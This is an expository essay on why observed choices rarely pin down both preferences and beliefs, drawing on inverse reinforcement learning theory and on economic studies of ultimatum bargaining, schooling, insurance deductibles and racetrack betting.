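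These rewards predict different choices once the dynamics change. Suppose a hiker decides each weekend whether to climb to a mountain hut or stay in the valley, which is worth 0. The climb has a reward of −2, he reaches the hut four times in five, and being there has a reward of 6. Climbing is therefore worth −2 + 0.8 × 6 = 2.8. If we set *h* to 5 for the hut and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting, the reward for climbing becomes −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2 and the reward for being at the hut falls to 1. Climbing is still worth 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so both rewards predict that he climbs on 94 per cent of weekends. Under the first, he puts up with the climb for the sake of the hut, while under the second, he enjoys climbing and is nearly indifferent to the hut.

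Then snow cuts the chance of reaching the hut to 0.3, and he knows it. Under the original reward the climb is worth −0.2, so he should climb on 45 per cent of weekends. Under the shaped reward it is worth 2.3, so he should climb on 91 per cent. The observer in this example was right about the climber's beliefs. An observer who is unsure of them has to consider every set of dynamics the climber might believe in, and for each one, different rewards can again fit the same choices.

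### When the way of planning is unknown too

The analysis so far assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility, with some noise, but real people also forget, procrastinate and misjudge. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without such an account.

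"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her false beliefs and biases. The observer knows her policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and must find a planner and a reward that together produce it. Any reward fits, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and follows her policy. A machine that tries to serve her therefore can't rule out a large loss. Whatever it does, there is a reward that fits her behaviour and under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest possible shortfall. Observing her in more environments need not help, because the policy already covers them all.

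The proof is trivial, as they say themselves, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd pairs have programs almost as short as any pair could have. The first combines a planner that follows the policy blindly with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes. The third reverses both parts of the second, so that the person always does what she likes least. Reversing the true pair in the same way describes someone who wants the opposite of everything she really wants and plans so perversely that she behaves identically. This reversed pair needs only a slightly longer program than the true one.

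The conclusion that simplicity misleads the observer also requires the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones. The paper offers this as a conjecture, with arguments it describes as mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe.

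Critics of this step note that the absurd pairs contain the policy, so their programs have to generate it. If the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to simulate her real desires and her real way of planning, then the sensible pair is the shortest after all, however complicated it is. Critics add that the reasoning they reject would also count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists everything that happens. Defenders answer that a sensible pair also determines which of a person's choices are mistakes, which her behaviour doesn't reveal in any simple way. Others doubt that the shortest account of a human being would contain a reward function. If it didn't, the simplest account would predict her behaviour well without identifying what she wants.

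The critics are right that the conjecture is unproved. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, though how much it matters depends on how many extra bits of program the reversal takes. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. If the reversal takes ten bits, the true pair starts out about a thousand times as probable as its opposite, but if it takes two, only four times. Observing more behaviour will not change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The number of bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

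One of their examples involves only ordinary planning. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he does hold them. Her desires and beliefs are opposite in the two cases, but she makes the same call. In practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann concede, one could find out which explanation is right by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but only by assuming a good deal about how she plans.

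### What has to be added

Showing Alice the cards works because it fixes her belief and leaves only her desire to infer. An observer can also do the reverse and fix the utility. Suppose an observer is sure that the driver has no feelings about ice. He takes the icy shortcut on 12 per cent of trips, the safe road is worth 8 to him, and getting through is worth 10. Under softmax choice with σ equal to 1, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value. If *q* is his probability of getting through,

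$$10q-8=\log\frac{0.12}{0.88}\approx-2$$

so *q* is 0.6, which is what he believes. The answer is only as good as the assumption about ice. If he did dislike it by one unit, his real probability would be 0.7, and the error would have moved from his utility to his beliefs.

Sport suits this method because the rules define what counts as winning. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred how the servers thought their aim affected their chances. They also had to restrict the form of those beliefs, because there were otherwise too many unknowns for the choices to determine.

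Another approach is to vary the payoffs while beliefs stay the same. When getting through becomes worth 12 instead of 10, the driver takes the shortcut on 31 per cent of trips, which means that its value to him has risen by 1.2. The prize rose by 2, so his probability of winning it must be 0.6. The gamble at the original prize was then worth 6. That equals the shortcut's whole value, so his feelings about ice add nothing to it. The observer has now learned both the driver's belief and his feelings about ice, but had to know how much the larger prize was worth to him. Raising the homeowner's payment in a flood doesn't help, because the observer doesn't know how much a dollar in a flood is worth to the homeowner.

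In her case, the observer needs something that changes her beliefs but not her utilities. Suppose she pays for tickets with chores, and would do 40 minutes' work today for a ticket that pays in a flood and 40 minutes for one that pays in a dry winter. After a bad forecast, she would do 60 minutes for the first and 30 for the second. If the forecast has changed only her probability of a flood, from *p* to *q*, then *q* is 1.5 times *p*, and 1 − *q* is 0.75 times 1 − *p*. The only solution is *p* = 1/3 and *q* = 1/2. She would therefore work 120 minutes for the first ticket if she were certain of a flood, and 60 for the second if she were certain of a dry winter, so the observer also learns that a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a flood. The doctor's response to evidence revealed much less, because the doctor's decisions showed only which loss was larger and did not measure either loss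 in a fixed unit such as minutes of work.

Economists call the assumption that the forecast affects only beliefs an exclusion restriction, and some of their estimators for sequential choices depend on one. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study people who start with a prior about what each option is worth and can learn more through effort. The prior may be wrong, and the observer doesn't know what it is. When little is known about the model's structure, the observer learns very little without exclusion restrictions. With them, the observer can identify parts of the utilities whatever the prior is. The observer can also recover the prior if people don't differ in ways the data omit. If they do, recovering it requires assuming that the prior is not too far from the truth.

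Decision theorists have also tried to separate beliefs from utilities by using richer kinds of choice. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding hypothetical choices, in which the person supposes that the states have given probabilities. If the homeowner would trade two dry dollars for one flood dollar when supposing that a flood has probability 1/2, a flood dollar is worth twice as much to her as a dry dollar. She actually trades them one for one, so her own probability of a flood is 1/3. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, instead uses a proxy, which is something related to the state that the person no longer cares about once she knows the state.

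A hydrologist's sealed forecast could serve as the proxy. Suppose the homeowner knows that 40 per cent of such forecasts predict high water. Bets that count only if the river floods show that she gives "high water" a probability of 0.6 in that case. The extra value of a dollar in a flood cancels out, because every payment in these bets occurs in a flood. Similar bets that count only if the winter is dry give 0.3. Her probability of a flood must then satisfy 0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.4, so it is again 1/3.

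Drèze's own solution relied on people who can influence which state occurs, and *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* also lets actions affect the outcome. In that theory, an observer can tell from someone's choices when a bet leaves her equally well off whatever happens. If insurance made a flood exactly as good for the homeowner as a dry winter, a worse forecast would give her no reason to put out more sandbags. The observer can use such bets to learn which payments are worth the same to her in different states, and then infer her probabilities.

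For sequential choices, the observer can watch the same person in several environments. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. From the hiker's habits in clear weather, the observer can infer that the value of the climb itself plus 0.8 times the value of the hut is 2.8. From his habits in snow, the observer can infer that the value of the climb plus 0.3 times the value of the hut is −0.2. Only a value of −2 for the climb and 6 for the hut satisfies both equations.

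The theorem assumes that he knows the dynamics in each environment. If he wrongly thinks that he has an even chance of reaching the hut in snow, he will climb on 73 per cent of snowy weekends. An observer who uses the true chance of 0.3 will then conclude that he hardly minds the climb and that the hut is worth 3.6 to him, and this reward will fit his choices in both kinds of weather perfectly. A third environment could reveal the mistake. On a route where he reaches the hut half the time and knows it, the recovered reward predicts that he will climb on 85 per cent of weekends, but he will climb on only 73 per cent.

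## What do bargaining and schooling studies show about assumed expectations?

Economists have met this problem in the ultimatum game, a bargaining game they use to find out whether people care about fairness. A proposer receives some money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who cares only about money and thinks the responder will accept any positive amount should offer the smallest one possible. In experiments, proposers often offer half, and economists have taken this as evidence that many people prefer to be fair. Manski showed that people who care only about money can make the same offer.

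### Six kinds of proposer

Suppose the proposer has *K* dollars and offers *c* of them. In Manski's example, a selfish proposer values an accepted offer at *K* − *c*, the amount he keeps. A fair-minded proposer values it at (*K* − *c*)*c*, the product of the two shares, which is largest when the shares are equal. A refused offer is worth zero to either of them. Each proposer also holds one of three beliefs about the chance of acceptance:

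- An optimist thinks that the chance rises steadily from 1/2 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half.
- A cautious proposer thinks that it is *c*/(*K* − *c*), which rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half.
- A pessimist thinks that it is *c*/*K*, so that only an offer of everything is sure to succeed.

The selfish optimist multiplies what he would keep by the chance of keeping it:

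$$(K-c)\left(\frac12+\frac cK\right)=\frac K2+\frac c2-\frac{c^2}{K}$$

The slope of this expression is 1/2 − 2*c*/*K*, which is zero when *c* is *K*/4, so he offers a quarter. For the selfish but cautious proposer, the expected gain from any offer up to half is (*K* − *c*) × *c*/(*K* − *c*), which equals *c*. His expected gain therefore rises with his offer until acceptance is certain at *K*/2. The fair-minded pessimist maximises *c*²(*K* − *c*)/*K*. Its slope is zero at 2*K*/3, so he offers two thirds, because he thinks the responder would refuse an even split half the time.

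| Belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | *K*/4 | *K*/2 |
| Cautious | *K*/2 | *K*/2 |
| Pessimistic | *K*/2 | 2*K*/3 |

Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. If responders behave as the optimist expects, an observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that all four are fair-minded, because a selfish person with correct beliefs would have offered a quarter.

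The selfish pessimist's expected gain from an offer is (*K* − *c*)*c*/*K*, which is the fair-minded proposer's utility divided by the constant *K*. An observer who assumes this proposer was sure of acceptance will therefore mistake his fear of refusal for concern for the responder, and will infer a utility function that values equal shares and fits his choices perfectly.

Rational expectations are also an odd assumption in this setting. To have them, proposers must know how often responders accept each offer, which depends on how many responders care about fairness. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that if the experiment is meant to discover what kinds of decision makers there are, assuming rational expectations means assuming that the subjects already know the answer. The paper drops the assumption for simple games of proposal and response and gets a less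 precise result, a range for the share of each type.

### Asking proposers what they expected

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, asked proposers for their expectations instead of assuming them. They ran the ultimatum game in March 2004 with members of a Dutch internet panel chosen to represent the population, and analysed the choices of 377 proposers and 335 responders. Each pair had 1,000 points to divide, worth 10 euros. Proposers chose among eight offers, from 0 to 1,000, which left out the even split so that they had to favour either themselves or the responder. Responders said which of the eight they would accept. After choosing, proposers estimated how many people in a hundred would accept each offer or, in half the cases, how many would refuse it. The wording affected the answers, so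 the statistical model adjusts for it.

Proposers underestimated how many responders would accept an offer of 450 points. *Actions and Beliefs*, an earlier version of the study (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2005), reports that 93 per cent would accept it, but proposers' estimates centred on about 50 per cent. Many proposers did, however, foresee that some people would reject a very generous offer. Only 55 per cent of responders would take all 1,000 points, and about 43 per cent rejected both very low and very high offers.

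The model describes people who dislike unequal outcomes. If *L* is how much less someone gets than the other player and *M* is how much more (one of the two is always zero), the utility of a division is

$$v=y-\lambda_1L-\lambda_2L^2-\mu_1M-\mu_2M^2$$

where *y* is the person's own payoff. Someone who cares only about money has zero for all four coefficients. A proposer multiplies *v* by the probability that the responder accepts, and makes a softmax choice among the eight offers. Bellemare and colleagues estimated the model once with proposers' stated probabilities and once with rational expectations, which gave every proposer the responders' true acceptance rates.

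In the *Supplement* to their 2008 paper, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest compare estimates that use stated beliefs with estimates that assume rational expectations. The average proposer's inequality-aversion coefficients, λ₁ and μ₁, are 0.30 and 1.31 with stated beliefs but 0.64 and 3.12 with rational expectations, so proposers appear more than twice as averse to inequality of either kind. Responders' coefficients change much less (λ₁ from 1.59 to 1.83, and μ₁ from 1.74 to 1.90). This would be expected if the assumption about beliefs caused the difference, because responders don't have to forecast what they will get.

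The doubling is uncertain because the rational-expectations estimates are imprecise, especially for λ₁, where a change of one standard error in the underlying constant multiplies or divides the figure by four. The doubling also depends on the size of the lead, because of the squared terms. With *L* and *M* in thousands of points in those terms, a lead of 100 points lowers the average proposer's utility by the equivalent of 288 points under rational expectations and 134 under stated beliefs. For a lead of 700 points, the reductions are nearly the same, at 1,040 and 1,028. The assumption therefore changed how people's apparent dislike of being ahead varied with the size of the lead, as well as how strong it was.

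Bellemare and colleagues could test the two sets of preferences because they had randomly assigned other panel members to a dictator game. The responder in that game must accept whatever the proposer gives, so beliefs about acceptance don't affect the proposer's choice. The researchers predicted dictators' gifts using the preferences estimated from the ultimatum game, with the probability of acceptance set to 1. The table gives the percentage of proposers who chose each amount.

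| Amount given | Ultimatum: actual | Stated beliefs | Rational expectations | Dictator: actual | Stated beliefs | Rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 67.1 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| 450 | 39.3 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 2.0 |
| 550 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
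| 700 or more | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The two models fit almost equally well in the ultimatum game overall, but the rational-expectations model did worse for proposers under 35. It predicted that 12 per cent of them would offer 150 points, when fewer than 2 per cent did. In the dictator game, it predicted that two thirds of people would give nothing, but only 7 per cent did.

A likely reason is that an offer of nothing is accepted only about one time in twenty. If proposers knew this, hardly any of them would make that offer, whatever their preferences, so their choices would be weak evidence of how they feel about keeping everything. The data therefore did little to constrain the estimates for that offer, and the estimates imply that keeping all 1,000 points bothers the average proposer less than keeping 850. Proposers who believed low offers were more likely to be accepted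 would have found them more tempting, so their choice not to make them is evidence of their preferences.

An observer who assumed uniform probabilities would have made a different mistake, taking a good deal of strategic caution for generosity. If every offer has an even chance of acceptance, offers differ only in how much the proposer likes the division, as in the dictator game. But 55 per cent of proposers in the ultimatum game offered more than half, while only 29 per cent of dictators gave that much.

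The 2005 version analysed the same data without squared terms and used the dictators' choices in the estimation instead of saving them for a test. It also tried a further assumption about beliefs, taking the stated probabilities at face value, without adjusting for the wording of the question or for any link between people's beliefs and their preferences. The estimated preferences were then similar under all three assumptions, because the dictators' and responders' choices largely determined them. Rational expectations still fitted the ultimatum offers worse, and the estimated noise in the proposers' choices was higher as a result. The proposers looked erratic because the model assumed the wrong beliefs, as happened with the driver whose reward the observer already knew.

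Bellemare and colleagues estimated beliefs and preferences separately, so they could explain why people made even offers. They simulated four groups of men without jobs, young or old and with more or less education, and all four mostly offered about half in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, the young, educated men gave the least. Their even offers in the ultimatum game were mainly a precaution against refusal, while older and less educated men made the same offers because they disliked inequality. Many laboratory experiments recruit students, who belong to the group whose even offers are the weakest evidence of fairness.

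This approach relies on the probabilities people report, and the proposers received no payment for reporting them accurately. One check is to see what the choices imply about preferences under weaker assumptions about beliefs. Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger did this in *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions about Beliefs* for the investment game, in which a sender entrusts money to someone who may return some of it. They calculated a range for the senders' preferences under each of several assumptions. The estimates that used stated beliefs fell inside the ranges they considered most reasonable.

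### Do students care what a degree pays?

Research on education has the same difficulty. Economists usually treat schooling as an investment. To learn how far its financial return influences young people's decisions, they have to assume what young people expect to earn. Manski describes three studies that made quite different assumptions. Richard Freeman (1971) assumed that a male student, whatever his own ability, expected to earn the average income of the men in an earlier cohort who had chosen the same subject. Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen (1979) assumed that young people knew how incomes with and without college really depend on ability, sex and military service, and took full account of their own ability when forecasting their income. Manski and David Wise (1983) assumed that applicants judged a college from their own score on the SAT, an admissions test, and the average score of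 its students.

Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, showed how much can depend on this difference. To illustrate his argument, suppose college adds 3 units to the lifetime income of able students and 1 unit to that of the rest, and that each group is half the population. Studying is as unpleasant for everyone as losing 2 units of income, apart from random variation in taste that makes enrolment a softmax choice with σ equal to 1. If students know how much college adds to the income of people of their own ability, its net value is 1 for the able and −1 for the rest, so 73 per cent of the able and 27 per cent of the rest enrol.

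Now suppose students see what graduates earn but not how able those graduates were, so they all expect the average gain. If that is 2, college is worth 0 to everyone and half of each group enrols. Graduates are then an even mixture of the two groups and do gain 2 on average, so the next cohort has no reason to expect anything different.

These students care a great deal about what a degree pays, but an economist with good data on ability and earnings concludes that they don't care at all. She correctly calculates that able students gain 3 from college and the others gain 1, and she assumes that the students know this too. Because the able students are no more likely to enrol, the only weight on income that fits her data is zero. If college came to pay everyone one unit more, and students saw this in graduates' earnings, enrolment would rise to 73 per cent, but she would predict no change.

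In Manski's model, ability varies continuously, and an economist estimates how steeply enrolment rises with ability. She assumes that able people like studying no more than others do, so she attributes the whole slope to income. When students ignore ability in forming their expectations, the slope measures only how the taste for studying varies with ability. If the taste doesn't vary, the slope is zero and she makes the mistake above. If able people do enjoy studying more, the slope is positive and she wrongly attributes it to income.

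In that second case, the students' expectations are wrong as well, though nothing they see contradicts them. Suppose three quarters of graduates are able. Their average gain is then 2.5, so everyone who looks at them expects 2.5, although the average over all young people is 2. Each cohort's graduates gain 2.5 on average, as the cohort expected, because the same kind of people enrol each time.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Hanushek objected that the results depend on the whole structure of the model, and that many of the central ones seem to vanish if tastes don't enter it systematically. This is a fair criticism of some of Manski's comparisons between the two kinds of expectation. It doesn't apply to the false conclusion that students are indifferent to money, which arises precisely when taste is unrelated to ability. Hanushek had hoped the paper would help explain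 why enrolment seemed slow to respond to the rising return to college. By one estimate, the extra pay that new workers got for a college education rose from roughly 30 per cent to 70 per cent between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The slow response is what we would expect if students didn't care about money, but also if they hadn't noticed the change.

Unlike the economist in the example, real researchers don't know what each group would gain from college, because nobody can observe what a graduate would have earned without the degree. People who enrol may differ from those who don't, and to correct for this, a researcher needs to know how they decided whether to enrol, which again depends on what they expected. Manski adds that young people face the same problem when they try to learn from older people's experience. Economists have argued for decades about the returns to schooling, and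 he finds it implausible that teenagers have got them right.

### What people expect to earn

In 2004, Manski wrote that there was still only the barest evidence on students' beliefs about the returns to schooling. Some surveys had asked college students what people in various occupations earn, and others had asked what they expected to earn themselves. Measuring what a student thinks college is worth requires her expected income both with and without a degree. Jeff Dominitz and Manski asked for both in a study of high school and university students in Madison, Wisconsin, published in 1996. A computer program explained probability to the students and then asked for the chances that they would earn more than various amounts at ages 30 and 40. The questions gave no reason why a student might have stopped at high school, because a student who imagined choosing to stop might also imagine being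 someone for whom that was a good choice. Manski counts the study among those in which teenagers gave largely sensible answers, though such answers can still be wrong about how much college adds to income.

In 1993, Dominitz asked adults what they expected to earn per week a year later, then interviewed them again to compare their expectations with their actual earnings. The expectations were reasonably close overall, but tended to be too optimistic and too confident.

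Expectations also differ between people whom economists have often treated as alike. Studies of saving have commonly assumed that uncertainty about future income is either the same for every household or proportional to the income the household expects. Dominitz and Manski found that people with the same median income expectation varied widely in how uncertain they were. Some economists had attributed differences in saving between similar households to differences in preferences, but a household that saves more may be less sure of next year's income.

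## Are insurance buyers and bettors averse to risk or mistaken about the odds?

Households routinely pay more for insurance than they can expect to get back in claims. Economists usually attribute this to risk aversion, but people who overestimate their chance of a loss would do the same. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues point out in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that, in the expected utility model, attitudes to risk can differ for either reason.

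Suppose a woman has a 5 per cent chance of making a claim on her car insurance this year. She would pay up to $50 extra to cut her deductible, the part of any claim she pays herself, from $1,000 to $500. The lower deductible would save her $500 one year in twenty, or $25 a year on average, so she is willing to pay twice what it would save her on average. She may think her chance of a claim is 10 per cent, in which case she expects to save $50.

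She may instead know the odds and dislike risk. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), the source of this example, represents that dislike by adding a penalty to a policy's average cost, equal to *r*/2 times the average squared cost, where *r* measures risk aversion. If *r* is 0.00222, the policy with the high deductible costs her $250 on average and carries a penalty of $122. With the low deductible and the extra $50, the average cost is $275 and the penalty is $97. Both add up to $372, so $50 is again the most she would pay for the low deductible.

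A third deductible separates the two explanations. To lower her deductible from $500 to $250, the woman who overestimates her risk would pay another $25, the same rate per dollar of cover as before. The woman who dislikes risk would pay only $18.61, because squaring makes the penalty shrink quickly as the possible loss gets smaller. An observer who sees choices from a longer menu of deductibles can estimate both *r* and the probability a buyer acts on, if the assumed shape of her utility is right.

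### Deductibles on cars and homes

Barseghyan and colleagues had such menus for 4,170 American households, each of which chose one deductible for collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. They used the insurer's records on more than 400,000 households to predict how likely each of the 4,170 was to make a claim.

They first assumed that households acted on these predicted probabilities, which gave an estimate of 0.0129 for *r*. A household with this *r*, if its risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, would refuse a coin toss on which it could lose $54, however large the prize for winning. The economist Matthew Rabin had warned in 2000 that expected utility theory leads to this kind of absurdity when it is used to explain caution over modest sums.

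They then let households act on a chance of a claim that differed from the predicted one, and estimated the difference. Households treated a 2 per cent chance like 8.3 per cent, a 5 per cent chance like 11.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance like 15.6 per cent, as if adding about six percentage points each time. The estimate of *r* fell to 0.00064, a twentieth of its earlier value.

The table shows what each model implies a household would pay to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, starting from a premium of $200.

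| Chance of a claim | Average saving | Risk aversion only | Risk aversion and distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 12.5% | $62.50 | $154 | $114 |

The models agree when the chance of a claim is 5 per cent, so an observer who saw only households with that risk could not choose between them. They differ at other risks because risk aversion alone makes the price rise too steeply with the chance of a claim. The households' choices depended much less on that chance.

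### Wrong beliefs and probability weighting

A household that treats 5 per cent like 11 may believe that the chance is 11 per cent. It may also know perfectly well that the chance is 5 per cent and still let it count for more. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this second possibility, probability weighting, into prospect theory in 1979. In their account people turn probabilities into decision weights, and unlikely events get more weight than their probability warrants. Both possibilities enter the model in the same place:

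$$U=(1-\Omega(\mu))\,u(\text{no claim})+\Omega(\mu)\,u(\text{claim})$$

Here μ is the predicted chance that a household will file a claim, and Ω(μ) is the number the household uses in place of μ when it chooses a deductible. Ω(μ) can be estimated from deductible choices, but Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that those choices don't show whether it is the household's belief about the chance of a claim or the weight the household gives to a chance it estimates correctly.

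Whether households misperceive their claim rates or know them and weight the probabilities doesn't matter for predicting which deductible they will pick next year, but it matters a good deal if the insurer starts printing the true claim rate on its renewal letters. A household that had overestimated its claim rate should then switch to a higher deductible, while a household that weights probabilities learns nothing new and should keep the one it has. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore say that the case for educating households about their risks is stronger if the distortion is a misperception, and may disappear if it is probability weighting.

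The shape of Ω let them rule out some other explanations. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that people feel an outcome as a loss when it is worse than they expected. In this setting, that makes Ω(μ) equal to μ + Λμ(1 − μ), where Λ is the strength of the feeling. Λ has to be about 3.2 to turn 2 per cent into 8.3 per cent, but it then turns 10 per cent into 39 per cent, whereas the households treated 10 per cent like 15.6 per cent. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment also gives too high a figure, turning 10 per cent into 33 per cent. Gul's formula for Ω also applies if a dollar is worth more after a claim by some fixed factor, as it was to the homeowner by the river after a flood, so that explanation fails here too, at least by itself.

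One result is a sign that the distortion may reflect mistaken beliefs about the odds. In a version of the model that let the distortion vary by household and type of cover, it varied most for non-collision damage to cars, where claims are rarest. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that people may judge a risk more accurately when they meet it more often. That is a guess, and settling it would take evidence of what the households believed the odds were.

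### What employees knew about their health plans

*Health Insurance for “Humans”* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) presents evidence of this kind from a large American employer. Its staff could choose between two health plans with the same doctors and treatments. The older plan cost them nothing and paid for nearly everything. The newer one gave a family $3,750 a year in a health savings account, but the family paid the first $3,750 of its medical bills and a tenth of the rest, until it had spent $6,250 in total. Choosing the newer plan therefore left a family somewhere between $2,500 worse off and $3,750 better off, before any tax advantage from saving more in the account.

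Only 11 per cent of employees had the newer plan in 2011, though about 60 per cent would have been better off financially with it that year if they had put half the permitted extra amount into the account. In a model that uses only the choices and the medical bills, the only possible explanation is extreme risk aversion, even though these employees were well paid, with about half earning more than $125,000.

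Early in 2012 the employer's insurance administrator sent a survey to 4,500 employees, and 1,661 answered. Handel and Kolstad linked the answers to each person's plan and medical claims. They reweighted the sample to match the workforce and found that only 35 per cent knew that the two plans had the same doctors. Among those in the older plan, 29 per cent expected the newer one to require more than 20 hours of paperwork a year. Only 6 per cent of the people who had been in the newer plan for a year expected that.

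Handel and Kolstad then estimated risk aversion several times, adding factors to the model each time. They express the results using a coin toss that pays $1,000 on a win. The table shows the loss at which the average employee would be indifferent between taking the toss and declining it. For someone who doesn't mind risk, that loss is $1,000.

| What the model allows for besides risk aversion | Loss that balances a $1,000 gain |
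|---|---|
| Nothing | $367 |
| Reluctance to switch plans | $813 |
| Reluctance, and misjudging one's own medical spending | $852 |
| Reluctance, and beliefs about which doctors each plan covers | $890 |
| Reluctance, and expected paperwork | $891 |
| Reluctance, and ignorance of the newer plan's deductible and other terms | $895 |
| All of these | $920 |

Most of the apparent risk aversion disappears once the model allows for people who just keep the plan they have. But knowledge matters too. When Handel and Kolstad left reluctance to switch out of the model and kept the survey answers, the figure was still $914. The two explanations cover much of the same behaviour, and either could cause the other. People may keep their plan because they know little about the alternative, or they may know little about it because they never meant to switch.

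Misjudging one's own medical spending, the false belief closest to a mistaken probability, made the least difference. Its figure of $852 lies within the margin of error around $813. False beliefs about the plans themselves mattered more. Employees who thought the older plan covered more doctors valued the newer one about $2,300 less than those who knew the truth, nearly as much as a family could lose by choosing it. An observer who allows for mistaken beliefs about medical risk, but assumes that people otherwise understand the plans, would miss most of the effect of people's false beliefs.

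There are two reasons for caution. Employees answered the survey after choosing a plan, and may have given answers that justified their choice. Handel and Kolstad doubt that this explains much, because people in the older plan mostly ticked "not sure" when they didn't know the newer plan's terms. Also, 71 per cent of them knew one of the newer plan's advantages, that money in its savings account carries over from year to year. The second reason is that the model assumes informed and uninformed people are equally averse to risk. If uninformed people are more averse, the model wrongly attributes some of their risk aversion to ignorance.

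In 2013 the employer withdrew the older plan and moved everyone to the newer one. The estimated harm to employees from bearing the extra risk depends heavily on the model. It averages $511 per person in a model that explains every choice by risk aversion, $148 in one that also allows for reluctance to switch plans, and $62 in one that also uses the survey answers.

Using the same firm's data, Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2015), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, found that informing people well enough to remove their misunderstandings would reduce welfare. Healthy people who learned that the cheaper plan suits them would leave the generous one. Those who remained would have higher medical bills on average, so the generous plan's price would rise and still more people would leave. In their simulation, the market for the generous plan nearly collapses.

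### Long shots at the racetrack

Bettors seem to have the opposite taste from insurance buyers, since they pay to take on risk. At American racetracks, the money bet on a race goes into a pool, the track takes a cut, and the winners share the rest, so a horse's odds depend on how much money people put on it. *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) collects the results of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favourite in every race would have lost 5.5 per cent of the money staked, while bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61 per cent.

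Economists have known of this favourite–longshot bias since 1949. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) describes how explanations for it followed fashions in economics. Early studies assumed that bettors knew the odds and liked risk, while later ones assumed that they overrate small chances.

Both explanations fit bets on the winner equally well. After an adjustment for the track's cut, a horse at 39/1 wins about one race in 54, so fair odds would be 53/1. Perhaps bettors know this and accept the worse odds for the thrill of a large win. Or perhaps they care only about the average payout and think the horse wins one race in 40. Snowberg and Wolfers could explain the returns at all odds either with a utility curve and correct beliefs, or with a curve of mistaken beliefs and no love of risk.

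They separated the explanations with what racetracks call exotic bets. An exacta, for example, pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Suppose one horse is at 4/1 and another at 9/1. Returns hardly vary in this range of odds, so neither explanation requires a bias here, and the horses' chances of winning are about one in five and one in ten. If the first horse wins, the other's chance of beating the rest of the field is 1/10 divided by 4/5, or one in eight. The exacta therefore pays one time in 40.

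Bettors who misperceive only small chances, and who consider the two steps one at a time, will judge both chances correctly and accept odds of 39/1. Bettors who love risk will accept shorter odds, because they already take 39/1 on single horses that win only one race in 54. The actual odds on such exactas averaged 39/1. For the reverse order, the same calculation gives a chance of one in 45 and odds of 44/1, which was also the actual average.

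The fit is much worse over the full range of odds. Across 197,551 exactas, the predictions based on misperception missed the actual price by 28 per cent on average, and those based on love of risk by 34 per cent. For trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, the average errors were 57 and 100 per cent. Snowberg and Wolfers also used the odds to predict which of the first two finishers had won. The misperception model's predictions were positively correlated with the results, while the risk-love model's were negatively correlated.

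The test depends on whether bettors judge the two steps of an exacta separately or as a single bet. Someone who judges it as a single bet exaggerates its small chance of winning and accepts exactly the same odds as someone who loves risk. Snowberg and Wolfers cite laboratory experiments in which people treat the steps separately, and their own results favour that view. Strictly, though, they reject both love of risk and any misperception of the bet as a whole.

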